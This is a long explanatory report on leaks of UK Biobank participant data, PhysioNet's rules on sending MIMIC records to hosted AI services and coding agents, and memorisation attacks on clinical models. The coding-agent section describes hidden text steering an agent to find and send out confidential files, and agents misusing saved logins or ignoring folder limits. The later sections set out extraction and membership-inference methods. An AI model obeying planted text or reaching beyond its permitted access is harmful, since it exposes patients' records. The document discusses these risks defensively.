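Two recent cases at UK Biobank show how access safeguards perform against people who have been approved, or who use the account of someone who has. In the first, approved researchers accidentally published volunteers' records along with their code. In the second, sellers in China advertised records on a consumer marketplace. As far as UK Biobank knows, nobody broke into its systems in either case, and the participant-level data it could trace came from projects it had approved.

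### How patient records end up in published code

Many journals ask researchers to publish the code behind their results so that others can check the work. Most researchers use GitHub, a website that hosts folders of code called repositories. In a typical accident, a researcher keeps a table of patient data in the same folder as the analysis code and uploads the whole folder to a public repository when a journal accepts the paper. Anyone can then download the table.

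Deleting the file afterwards does not undo the exposure. Git, the program underlying GitHub, keeps earlier versions of the folder, so a visitor can still open one that contains the table. Other users may have made their own copies, and archives such as Software Heritage save public code automatically. UK Biobank has also had to get data removed from an archive, as Collins (2026) told volunteers in March.

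UK Biobank first found participant-level data in a public repository in 2022. It had the researcher remove the data and reminded everyone of the rules, but it found more cases as more journals asked for code. Between July and December 2025 it sent 80 legal notices demanding removal. By 23 April 2026, Oxford privacy researcher Luc Rocher had counted 110 notices covering 197 repositories. The file in the Guardian's test contained data on about 413,000 people.

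These counts are only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. They leave out repositories that researchers cleaned up at UK Biobank's request, and the notices do not show how many rows of data each repository held. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Rocher puts the number of public leaks in the past year at "hundreds".

Collins correctly told volunteers that only a small proportion of researchers had done this. UK Biobank had approved over 20,000 scientists, so even if each of the 197 repositories belonged to a different person, fewer than one in a hundred were responsible. But a single researcher was enough to expose most of the volunteers, because the largest known file included about five in six of them.

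### Takedown by copyright notice

UK Biobank's agreement binds the researcher's institution but not GitHub, which never signed it. To make GitHub act when a researcher ignores its emails, UK Biobank has mostly used copyright notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

The Act protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes the material after receiving a valid notice. The sender identifies the material, states a good-faith belief that its use is unauthorised, and declares under penalty of perjury that they act for the copyright owner. Because the process does not need a judge and the website has a strong reason to comply, it is quicker than anything American privacy law offers a British charity.

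Copyright is an odd way to protect patients, though. It covers original expression, and the US Supreme Court held in 1991 that it does not cover facts, such as the names and numbers in a telephone directory. UK Biobank could argue that its selection and arrangement of the data are original, but a diagnosis code and a date are facts. A researcher who objected to a takedown could send a counter-notice, and GitHub would normally restore the material unless UK Biobank sued. Few researchers would probably try this, since they would be defending a breach of their own institution's contract.

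GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so outsiders can count them, but they can also see which repositories held patient data and look for surviving copies. A notice does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, and it has no legal force on sites outside American jurisdiction, such as Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site that UK Biobank also searches.

### Checking code before it goes public

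In spring 2026, UK Biobank gave researchers more responsibility for preventing exposures. It made its training module on code repositories compulsory on 31 March, a little over two weeks after the Guardian's story. It also gave researchers until 30 April to search all their old repositories for participant data. Since then, they have had to run the Git Audit Tool on new files before posting them. The tool searches a repository, including its earlier versions, and lists files that may be sensitive. UK Biobank threatens researchers who break the policy with permanent bans and legal proceedings.

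Checking code before it is uploaded is better than removing data afterwards, because someone could copy a file in the 24 hours that UK Biobank says its automated search may take to reach a new repository. However, researchers have to remember to run the new tool, and those who upload a whole folder in a hurry are probably also the most likely to skip the check. UK Biobank would normally learn that they had skipped it only if its own search later found data.

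The policy also closes a loophole involving synthetic data, the artificial records that researchers share so that others can try out their code. UK Biobank forbids researchers from shuffling the participant codes on real records and calling the result synthetic. It requires them to build synthetic data from published summaries or from simulations that need no individual records. It also tells them not to use seven-digit identifiers, which look like real participant codes and would presumably set off false alarms.

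UK Biobank's Oversight Committee expects the problem to resolve itself once researchers no longer hold downloaded data, because their folders will contain nothing to upload by mistake. This seems a little optimistic, since UK Biobank warns in its code policy that scripts written for its online platform can carry participant data into a repository. Ending downloads would still make accidental exposures on the scale of 413,000 people much less likely.

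These researchers had gained access honestly, under their real identities, and their institutions had promised to keep the data private. The 2025 exposures show that a contract and a general course are not enough when thousands of people keep patient data next to code they are expected to publish. They do not show whether the module on code works, because UK Biobank made it compulsory only after sending that year's 80 notices.

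Collins assured volunteers in March that there had "not been any hack or data breach of UK Biobank". The denial of a hack is fair, because nobody got into UK Biobank's systems. Whether there was a data breach depends on the definition. British data protection law defines a personal data breach to include accidental disclosure, and pseudonymised records are personal data when UK Biobank holds them. It is less clear whether UK Biobank or the researcher's institution was legally responsible for a copy on the institution's computers. By the time UK Biobank was planning to reopen its platform, Collins was warning researchers that posting participant data with code was a material breach of their agreement.

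### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. Over the next three days, staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. The vast majority offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data.

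The listing in the tip described tables of health records, including diagnosis codes, for all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank staff posed as potential buyers, and the seller sent them screenshots. The analysts used these to trace the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital.

An outside firm that monitors the web for UK Biobank later obtained five datasets connected with the listings. Four were public summary statistics. The fifth contained participant-level data, including some health outcomes, and the firm's analysts traced it to Tongji Hospital.

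UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 17 April and the government on 20 April. Its full board heard about the listings only on 21 April, a week after the emailed tip, although UK Biobank already ranked loss or publication of its data as its highest strategic risk. By that morning, the listings it had reported to the government appeared to be gone. UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone on 23 April, at the government's request. In the nine days between the tip and the closure, anyone else who knew how to take records off the platform could have kept doing so.

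### What the early reports got wrong

The first news stories mostly blamed the hospitals. The Sun Malaysia's *UK health data of 500,000 listed for sale in China* reported that the data minister, Ian Murray, told parliament that three Chinese research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. TechRepublic's *UK Biobank Data of 500K Listed for Sale in China* said the institutions were accused of trying to sell the data. UK Biobank asked other outlets to correct stories saying it had been "hacked".

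The Oversight Committee's June report gives a different account. In two of the three cases, the seller had never been registered with UK Biobank and used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital and the other was a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital. UK Biobank believes they altered the data on the platform and exported it as if it were research results, which was possible because the platform did not check outputs. The platform had blocked users from downloading the original files since August 2024, so the export was not a legitimate download.

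The remaining case, which led to the bans on Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and the China-Japan Union Hospital, is still unclear. The listing offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant codes from the two hospitals' joint project. But UK Biobank matched the dataset that the Beijing hospital got from the seller to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, and asked that hospital and its partners to explain. The seller may have had data from both projects, which would suggest a trade in copies more than a single dishonest insider, or may have copied the screenshot from somewhere else.

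The executive summary of the June report overstates the evidence about this listing. It attributes all three listings to individuals who altered data and exported them from the platform, but it identifies neither the individual nor the method for this one.

UK Biobank's chief scientist, Naomi Allen, blamed "rogue researchers" in a BBC interview quoted by TechRepublic. That is only partly right, because neither known seller was a registered researcher. Their registered colleagues either shared their own accounts or failed to protect them, and the June report does not establish which. Louise Thomas, a professor at the University of Westminster who works with UK Biobank's images, told the Science Media Centre she was "very shocked" and asked whether anyone still casually shares login details, which people in busy laboratories quite often do.

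### How far to trust the corrected account

The June report's explanation that the accounts were borrowed comes from the lead researchers at the two hospitals, and UK Biobank could not verify it independently. A lead researcher explaining a serious breach has an obvious reason to blame someone junior who was not officially on the project. The explanation may well be true, and the Second Xiangya researcher gave UK Biobank a name, but nobody outside the hospital appears to have interviewed that person.

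The first listing could also have come from data that the Second Xiangya project had downloaded under the old rules. The project had been running for several years and still held those files, so a seller could have copied them without accessing the platform. UK Biobank has not explained publicly how it ruled this out.

By June, the company that runs the platform had given UK Biobank logs going back to mid-2024, and UK Biobank had started to review them. The logs should show which account exported which file and when, but they can't identify the person using the account, and UK Biobank warned that they might be incomplete.

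The investigation was not fully independent. According to UK Biobank, three members of the investigating committee were UK Biobank trustees and two were outside members of its information governance committee. An independent risk expert assisted them. UK Biobank's general counsel was the investigating committee's secretary and also one of the executives it interviewed. The report is still quite critical of UK Biobank, which makes it more credible.

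The table sets out which gates worked in each case, on the best account available.

| Case | What UK Biobank had approved | What failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data published with code | The researcher, the project and the institution | The researcher's care with files on their own computer | UK Biobank's searches, and the Guardian's investigation |
| Listing traced to the Second Xiangya Hospital | The project and the account's owner, but not the seller | Control of the account, and the platform's limits on exports | An anonymous email |
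| Listing with data from Shanghai and codes from Beijing | Both projects | Unknown | UK Biobank's search after the email |
| Listing traced to Tongji Hospital | The project and the account's owner, but not the seller | Control of the account, and the platform's limits on exports | UK Biobank's search after the email |

In the two borrowed-account cases, the identity check had worked for the registered colleagues, who were apparently genuine researchers. The borrowers used those accounts without going through the check or the compulsory training.

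In a fourth report, received on 25 April, another anonymous researcher alleged that MUMDATA, a Chinese data analysis and training company, was using UK Biobank data without permission. The informant supplied chat records and a sample dataset, which UK Biobank could not conclusively link to any project. UK Biobank did trace a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, and it told the university to have the material removed and explain its relationship with the company. A screenshot is much less serious than a full dataset, but it suggests that records had spread further than UK Biobank knew.

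### Whether anyone bought the data

Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that "the vendor", apparently Alibaba, did not believe anyone had bought from the three listings before they were removed. John Danesh, a Cambridge professor who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, went further in June and told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank's swift action had "prevented any data from being sold".

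The evidence does not support such a firm statement. Sellers use Xianyu to find customers and then send files by other means, and some of the listings mentioned Quark, an online storage service. Buyers could presumably have paid outside Xianyu too, in which case Alibaba would have no record of the payment. The hospital in Beijing and UK Biobank's monitoring firm both obtained participant-level data that they connected with the listings, so at least some sellers were willing and able to supply it, and they may have had other customers.

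Murray said that at least one of the three datasets appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. For the first listing, that claim came from the seller, and the screenshots showed only a small part of the data. The claim is plausible because an approved project can have access to every volunteer's records, but a seller has a reason to exaggerate.

Volunteers could also have misunderstood how much the data revealed about them. Collins told them in April that the data contained no dates of birth, but Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports Murray as saying that the data could include month and year of birth, along with sex, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits. Both statements can be true because UK Biobank withholds the exact day, though the Guardian's reporter had needed only the month and year.

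### Whether the problem is specific to China

All the institutions UK Biobank has linked to the listings are Chinese. This gives some support to critics of its openness to China, but there are two reasons for caution. About one in five successful applications for UK Biobank data had come from China, as Rocher and Morley note, so one would expect some of any misuse to occur there. UK Biobank also found these cases by searching a Chinese marketplace after a tip about it. An equally thorough search elsewhere might have found sellers in other countries, or none.

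Accidental uploads are a problem wherever researchers publish code, so a ban on one country would not prevent uploads by researchers elsewhere, including in the UK. Inoue similarly argues that the main concern with the listings is the movement of data out of approved research, rather than international collaboration or commercial involvement in itself.

### Volunteers, researchers and regulators

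Relatively few volunteers withdrew. Between 23 April and 22 May, UK Biobank received 1,716 calls and emails from participants about the incident, and 276 people asked to withdraw, about one in 1,500 of those it could still contact. By the end of the period, 158 of them had confirmed their withdrawal, 9 had changed their minds and 109 had not yet decided. Most of those who confirmed withdrew completely, so researchers can no longer use their data or samples.

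These figures may somewhat understate the damage. When some participants asked to withdraw, UK Biobank sent them more information and waited for them to confirm. Withdrawing also cannot remove a person's record from copies that have already leaked, so participants have less reason to do it. These volunteers are unusually committed, having given their time and blood to the study. NHS patients have been quicker to opt out. Rocher and Morley recall that 1.5 million people opted out of wider uses of their data during a dispute over a planned central database of English GP records, which the government abandoned in 2016.

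According to the June report, volunteers were most upset about learning of the sale from the news. UK Biobank posted a message on its website at about the same time as Murray's statement, but did not start emailing volunteers until 28 April. It had no working email address for about 112,000 of them, so it sent them letters, the last on 7 May, more than three weeks after the tip. The committee concluded that this had taken too long. It also apologised on UK Biobank's behalf for not moving quickly enough to police how researchers used the data.

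Honest researchers bore much of the burden. UK Biobank stopped analyses that were already running and at first told users to expect the platform back in early May. It was still waiting for permission to reopen in November. It offered to extend every project by six months, which helps a funded laboratory more than a doctoral student whose stipend is running out. Thomas said work had "ground to a halt" and called the recommendations "perhaps unnecessarily strong". She worried especially about imaging research that is hard to do on the platform. Rocher thought the recommendations did not go far enough and pointed out that auditing institutions cannot recover data that has already leaked online.

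UK Biobank reported the incident to the ICO, the Charity Commission, the Human Tissue Authority and the research ethics committee that approves its work. The Health Research Authority, which appoints the committee, said in June that it was investigating under its standard procedures. The separate inquiry by the ICO's criminal team did not target UK Biobank itself.

A recent British case suggests that such an inquiry may not end in a prosecution, even when the suspect is within the authorities' reach. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident* that the ICO cautioned a hospital insider who had tried to sell the princess's medical records. Those records named her, so the potential harm was much more obvious than in the UK Biobank case.

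UK Biobank is now trying to find out how many other copies exist. In September 2026, it hired contractors to check whether about 1,000 institutions had deleted their data, and skipped competitive tendering on grounds of extreme urgency, according to a notice on the government's procurement website (Find a Tender, 2026).

### Other health datasets

Some of the Xianyu listings also mentioned China Kadoorie Biobank, All of Us and the Finnish genetic study FinnGen, and UK Biobank warned all three. Thomas took this as a sign that the problem was not unique to UK Biobank. However, most of the listings offered only analysis help or public summaries, and a mention does not show that anyone had leaked the other studies' records. The NIH's early embargo breach was much milder because it concerned the timing of a publication.

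The June report does not name MIMIC among the datasets in the listings, but MIMIC is open to both kinds of breach. PhysioNet's users download the files to their own machines and promise to publish their code, the same combination that led UK Biobank's researchers to expose data by mistake. A dishonest user would already have the records and would not need to disguise them as results. The PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* repeats a long-standing criticism of this kind of sharing, that a custodian has little effective oversight once data leave its controlled environment, and this applies to every copy of MIMIC on a user's laptop.

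People used to have little incentive to sell MIMIC, because researchers could get it free within a few weeks. PhysioNet's country blocks may have changed this. A student in Shanghai who needs a blocked dataset for a thesis can no longer apply for it, but other people in the city probably still have copies from before July 2025.

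## Sending restricted records to outside AI services

A researcher who would never sell MIMIC's records or post them online may still send them to a hosted language model, one that runs on a company's computers. The researcher may want to extract diagnoses from thousands of discharge summaries or just fix a program that keeps crashing. Either way, the company receives patient records without having signed PhysioNet's agreement.

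### What happens to the text

When a researcher pastes a discharge summary into a chatbot, the browser encrypts the text before sending it, and the company's servers decrypt it so that the model can process it. Automated filters may check it for signs of misuse. The model converts the text into a large set of intermediate numbers, which the company may temporarily store, or cache, to answer follow-up questions with less computation. The chatbot also saves the conversation so that the user can return to it.

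Programs usually reach a model through a software interface called an API, which gives customers more control over storage. OpenAI does not train its models on text sent this way unless the customer opts in. By default, though, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for misuse, or longer if the law requires it, and these logs may include prompts and answers.

Consumer accounts offer less protection. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided to train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they objected. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, it also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who agreed. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that even when users object, the company may still use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safeguards team. A discharge summary that describes an overdose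 might be flagged.

### Why PhysioNet treats this as sharing

PhysioNet's agreement forbids users from sharing access with anyone else, and nobody at the AI company has passed PhysioNet's checks. Once the company has stored a note, neither PhysioNet nor the researcher controls what happens to it. A hacker might steal the logs, a court might order the company to keep them, or the company might change its terms.

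A 30-day log probably poses little danger to any one patient, because the notes are de-identified and the company has little reason to search them. But researchers can send a great deal of text. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tested 14 models on cases built from MIMIC-IV, with 2,592 exchanges per model. Five of the models were closed, meaning that outsiders can normally use them only through a company's service, and those five account for 12,960 exchanges. One of them, GPT-5.4 mini, also graded all 14 models' answers against the patient's record. A study that tested only local models could still send records out if it used a hosted model as the grader.

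PhysioNet objects to companies keeping or using the records for their own purposes, but not to cloud computing itself, since it distributes MIMIC through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

### The 2023 and 2025 notices

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, PhysioNet published *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*. PhysioNet told users that the data use agreement prohibits sending MIMIC data to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API, and suggested four alternatives: Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude. Azure users had to opt out of human review, and PhysioNet gave them reasons to cite, including that they had no right to let Microsoft process the data for abuse detection. For the other services, PhysioNet relied mainly on the companies' promises about training. The notice did not mention how long any of the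 companies stored the data.

In September 2025, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) dropped the list. PhysioNet now strongly recommends running models locally. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it does not retain the data, train on them or let staff review them. PhysioNet warns that a service offering "zero data retention" may still keep data through internal logging or caching. It endorses no service and tells researchers to avoid any whose practices they cannot fully verify.

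The newer notice repeats that the agreement forbids sending data through APIs, but then sets conditions for doing so. PhysioNet presumably does not count a company as a recipient if it keeps none of the data and nobody there looks at it.

PhysioNet had good reason to stop recommending services. Its 2023 notice described Claude as not training on users' prompts by default, but by late 2025 this was no longer true of consumer accounts. A small staff with a backlog of applications could hardly keep up with every company's terms. But thousands of researchers now have to read those terms separately, and most will do it less well than one specialist would. A short list of acceptable set-ups, each with the date PhysioNet last checked it, would probably prevent more mistakes than the disclaimer does.

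### One note, three models

Suppose the doctoral student in Lisbon now has access to MIMIC's discharge summaries and wants to know whether one mentions earlier kidney disease.

A researcher who pastes restricted records into a consumer chatbot breaks the rule against sharing them. Turning off training does not help, because the company still stores the conversation, and deleting the chat afterwards does not undo the sharing. Paying for a better plan may not help either. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes its Pro and Max plans, and the ordinary chat interfaces of its Team and Enterprise plans, from zero data retention.

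She may send the same note to an enterprise service with retention turned off, if the company also rules out training and human review. She has to check that the setting covers the account, the model and every feature she uses. Her university's contract is not enough by itself, because Anthropic turns on zero data retention separately for each organisation's account, and OpenAI lets a customer turn off zero data retention for a single project, which might be hers.

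The simplest choice is to run a model on her own machine. PhysioNet allows local models "without restrictions", although its other rules still apply to what she publishes. She should check that the software is running the model locally and turn off any web search. For example, an agent that looks up medical papers might put a patient's exact findings into a search query, which would send them outside her computer even with a local model.

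### Zero data retention in practice

Even with zero data retention, OpenAI and Anthropic may keep some data after answering a customer. The table shows what they may keep.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading files for later use | The files, until the customer deletes them or they expire | The files, until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Submitting a large batch of requests | The batch data, until the customer deletes them | The batch data, for 29 days |
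| Running code on the company's servers | Temporary files, until the session's container expires | Files and other session data, for up to 30 days |
| Caching a prompt | Encrypted intermediate numbers, for up to 24 hours | Intermediate numbers in memory, until the cache expires |

The row on batches matters most for research on clinical notes. A researcher with 50,000 discharge summaries would naturally submit them as a batch, which is cheaper than sending them one at a time, but the protection does not cover batches. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its software to block such a request, so the researcher might get the results back without noticing that the records were not covered.

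PhysioNet mentions caching as a possible problem but sets no time limit, so careful researchers could disagree about whether caching data for 24 hours counts as retention.

Providers also make exceptions for safety. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, whatever the customer has arranged. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a customer after written notice. Read literally, PhysioNet's requirement that a service must not store MIMIC data would exclude any service with such an exception. PhysioNet probably did not intend that, since hardly any commercial service would qualify.

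Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days by default, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. The policy also applies on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, where the retained data stay with the cloud provider. A researcher who chose Bedrock on PhysioNet's advice in 2023 could therefore break the 2025 rule just by switching to a newer model that the policy covers.

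*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from this policy after complaints from business customers. The headline overstated the change, because 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026. Eligible customers had only a temporary exemption for their own internal business applications, which may not cover a university's research. Anthropic is also introducing a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. OpenAI, by contrast, committed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, but only to API customers it approves.

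Researchers can easily confuse HIPAA compliance with zero data retention. A hospital may send identifiable patient records to an AI company under a contract called a business associate agreement, which requires safeguards such as encryption but lets the company store the data. A tool that a hospital has approved for records with real patients' names may therefore still be off limits for MIMIC, even though MIMIC contains no real names.

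### Coding agents

A user can also send records to a company without pasting or uploading anything, by using a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs on the user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs locally, but the company's *Data policies* explains that it sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. If the agent opens a file or runs a command that prints data, what it reads becomes part of the next prompt.

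Suppose the student in Lisbon asks an agent why two of her tables will not merge. The agent prints the first five rows of each to compare the columns, which sends those rows to the company. She may have approved the command without realising what it would print. In *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants*, Smith, Roff and Brown regard accidental transmission like this as the main realistic threat for most researchers.

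Smith and colleagues wrote their guide for ecologists, but most of the leaks they describe could happen with hospital data:

- An error message may quote a value from the data, and the user pastes it into a chat.
- A saved notebook may contain printed rows from an earlier session.
- A statistical model fitted in R, a common programming language for research, may keep a copy of its training data, which an agent can read after the user has removed the original table.
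- A start-up file may connect R to an AI service every time it opens, long after the user has forgotten setting it up.

Telling an agent to stay inside one folder offers limited protection, because the instruction is usually part of a prompt, which the agent can fail to follow. Text hidden in a document or a downloaded program can also cause an agent to search for confidential files and send them out. Agents can publish code on GitHub, so one that uploads a whole project folder could repeat the UK Biobank exposures without the researcher touching the data file.

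The download tool that PhysioNet (2026) released in November saves the researcher's login. An agent that can run commands on the same computer could presumably use that login to download restricted data that the researcher never meant it to see.

With Claude Code, too, retention depends on the type of account. Anthropic keeps consumers' sessions for 30 days or five years, depending on whether they allow their data to be used for training, and business customers' sessions for 30 days by default. If a user reports a bug, Anthropic receives the full conversation and keeps it for five years. The program may also store sessions on the user's own computer for up to 30 days, so patient records can end up in a folder that the researcher might not think to delete.

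Smith and colleagues recommend developing code on simulated data and then running it on the real data without the agent. For extra safety, they suggest keeping the real data on a separate computer. MIMIC users have an easier option, because PhysioNet offers a small demonstration version of MIMIC-IV that anyone may download. An agent can write and test a program on the demonstration data, and the researcher can then run it on the full database. The researcher still has to avoid pasting errors and results from the full database back into the agent.

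### Stricter rules at other repositories

ICPSR, a large social science data archive at the University of Michigan, reasons about retention much as PhysioNet seems to, but its rule for restricted data is stricter. ICPSR (2025) treats giving data to a public chatbot as redistributing them to the company that runs it, according to its policy on language models. It does not regard a university-licensed model that retains nothing as a recipient, and lets researchers use one for public data with permission. For restricted data, however, it requires a model isolated on a secure network with no internet access, which rules out cloud services that PhysioNet would accept.

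Individual studies can be stricter still. According to ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*, the NSHAP study of health and ageing bans uploads to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot by name, and considers requests to use university-licensed models case by case, even for the public version of its data.

The NIH's position on prompts is close to PhysioNet's. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* treats entering controlled-access genetic data into a public AI tool as breaking the user's promise not to transfer the data.

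### Whether researchers comply

Nobody appears to have counted how many published studies involved sending MIMIC data to a hosted model and how many of those met PhysioNet's conditions. Most of the evidence comes from authors' accounts of their own practices.

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), which tested 13 models on questions about MIMIC radiology reports, has one of the fullest statements on how restricted records were handled. The team used only Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and states that it confirmed zero data retention on both, with no training and no human review. Its published code contains no report text and fetches examples from the restricted dataset when it runs. The team also used Claude Code to help run the experiments, and states that no report text went to any service outside the two it had configured.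 For this to be true, the coding agent must not have sent report text to any other service. This is possible, because Claude Code can work through Bedrock or Vertex AI, but a reader cannot check it.

Even with a project's files, an auditor may be unable to confirm that it complied with the rules for sending restricted records to outside AI services. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, examined an archived project that had planned 300 requests to five families of models about MIMIC chest X-rays. The audit found that 60 requests had used the wrong instructions and that two saved reports were empty. But Kozłowski could not determine from the code what the account settings had been at the time, and so declined to certify that the project had followed PhysioNet's rules. Researchers who want to be able to prove compliance later should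 save a dated copy of the settings and the contract before sending anything.

There are some signs that people break the rules. *Data Access and Governance*, a handbook chapter on research data, describes a researcher who sends staff emails, trainees' evaluations and de-identified notes to a commercial model under a standard enterprise agreement and assumes that this is compliant. The chapter asserts that this happens regularly but does not measure how often.

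PhysioNet could find out more with modest effort. In October 2026 it added lists of the papers that cite each dataset, so it could take a random sample of recent MIMIC papers, pick out those that used hosted models, and ask the authors for their settings. This would miss unpublished work and the use of coding agents, which many authors do not mention, but it would at least show how many researchers know about the rule.

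### Researchers without their own hardware

The main objection to these rules is that they favour well-funded laboratories. The largest open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, need a server with several expensive graphics cards. Zero data retention from OpenAI or Anthropic requires the company's approval, which a university with a large contract will get more easily than a student paying by credit card. The rules may also keep MIMIC's users from the strongest models, which are the most worth testing before hospitals adopt them.

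Open-weight models are part of the answer, because they have become good enough for much of this work. In tests by Du and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5 met 69.4% of the scoring criteria in English, slightly more than the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, at 68.3%. Claude was somewhat more consistent over a whole conversation. GLM-5 is too large for an ordinary workstation, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which can fit on one good graphics card when compressed, scored 66.3% and beat GPT-5.4. Newer closed models have since come out, so the best of them may now be ahead.

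Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, used only locally deployed models to protect privacy. Their system correctly diagnosed 90.4% of 80 MIMIC patients with abdominal pain, compared with 88.8% for doctors in an earlier study. The difference is only about one patient, and the doctors worked under different conditions, with all the test results available from the start. But the result makes it hard to argue that useful research on MIMIC needs a hosted model. Simpler jobs need even less computing power, as the Alabama team showed by sorting drug names with a small model on a single graphics card.

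Universities can also provide access to AI tools. CUIMC, Columbia University's medical centre, gives staff a list of those approved for sensitive data, including a version of ChatGPT and a suitably configured Bedrock. A MIMIC user there would still have to check the tool's data retention, but would not have to negotiate with a company alone. This does not help people at institutions without such contracts, many of them in poorer countries.

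The objection is strongest when the research is about the hosted model itself. A researcher who wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2 misreads discharge summaries cannot test Qwen instead. Without an exemption from the 30-day rule, that researcher would have to use synthetic notes, which may lack the abbreviations, contradictions and copied-forward errors that make real notes difficult.

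## Models trained on restricted records

If the doctoral student in Lisbon trains her kidney failure model on her own computer, no AI company receives the records. Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. She may want to publish this file so that hospitals and other researchers can use the model. The file doesn't list patients' records, but the model may have memorised some of them.

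### How a model can give away its training data

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit the examples better. Most of what the model learns is general, such as which drugs doctors give for sepsis, but it can also improve the fit by storing details of a single patient. This happens most with unusual records and with records that the program processes many times.

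An extraction attack tries to recover details of the training records from a model. An attacker might type the start of a discharge summary and check whether the model continues with the real text.

Membership inference tries only to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record, a score that is low when the model gives the record a high probability. An unusually low loss suggests that the record was in the training set. The attacker must already have the record, or something close to it, so success reveals only that the patient was in the training data. For a model trained on MIMIC, that means the patient went to a certain hospital in Boston. The disclosure would be much worse if the model were trained only on people with HIV, because it would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

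Researchers also use membership inference to gauge memorisation. They usually report the attack's AUC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

These attacks often fail on large language models trained on web text, because the training set is huge and training goes through most of it only a few times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, often going through it several times. Many clinical language models are made this way.

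### An early test on MIMIC notes

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, studied whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on notes that still contained names. MIMIC-III, an older version of the database, had no real names, so the researchers gave its patients invented ones. The names of 27,906 patients appeared in the notes at least once. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, on these notes.

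The team gave the model sentences of the form "Mr Smith is a patient with" followed by a blank, and ranked the possible diagnoses by how well they fitted. The AUC, here the chance that a diagnosis the patient had would outrank one they did not, was 0.61. That is better than guessing, but an attacker who ignored the name and ranked diagnoses by how common they were would have scored 0.93. Putting the patient's name in front of every sentence in the notes raised the AUC only to 0.62.

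The team also had the models generate 500,000 samples of text each and picked out the 100 names most likely to be memorised. Of these, 16 belonged to patients when the models were trained on the ordinary notes, and 84 did when the patient's name was added in front of every sentence. The models could reveal names if the notes repeated them often enough, but they rarely linked them to the right illness. Only 4% of the generated sentences that contained both a patient's name and a condition were correct.

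The result was reassuring mainly for BERT and for notes like MIMIC's, where only 0.3% of sentences mention the patient's surname. Lehman and colleagues warned that models built to generate text might memorise more. They advised researchers to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified data, citing MIMIC as an example, but PhysioNet later took a stricter view.

### Tests on newer models

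*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV's coded records instead of its notes. Given the first few diagnoses, drugs and test results in a patient's record, the model generates a likely continuation. The researchers removed the codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, generated many continuations, and flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them.

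When given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. When given the first 50 codes, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, 72% of them correctly. It also flagged 162 patients for substance abuse, 58% of them correctly, and 23 for infectious diseases, 41% of them correctly. Only 5–7% of patients had each type of diagnosis, so the model did far better than chance. It still missed most patients with these diagnoses, including 89% of those with a mental health condition.

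A correct prediction does not prove memorisation, because a good doctor could make many of the same predictions. One flagged patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, which often points to HIV. The team was more worried about a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department with a history of falls and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. This could also reflect a general pattern, since heavy drinkers fall more often.

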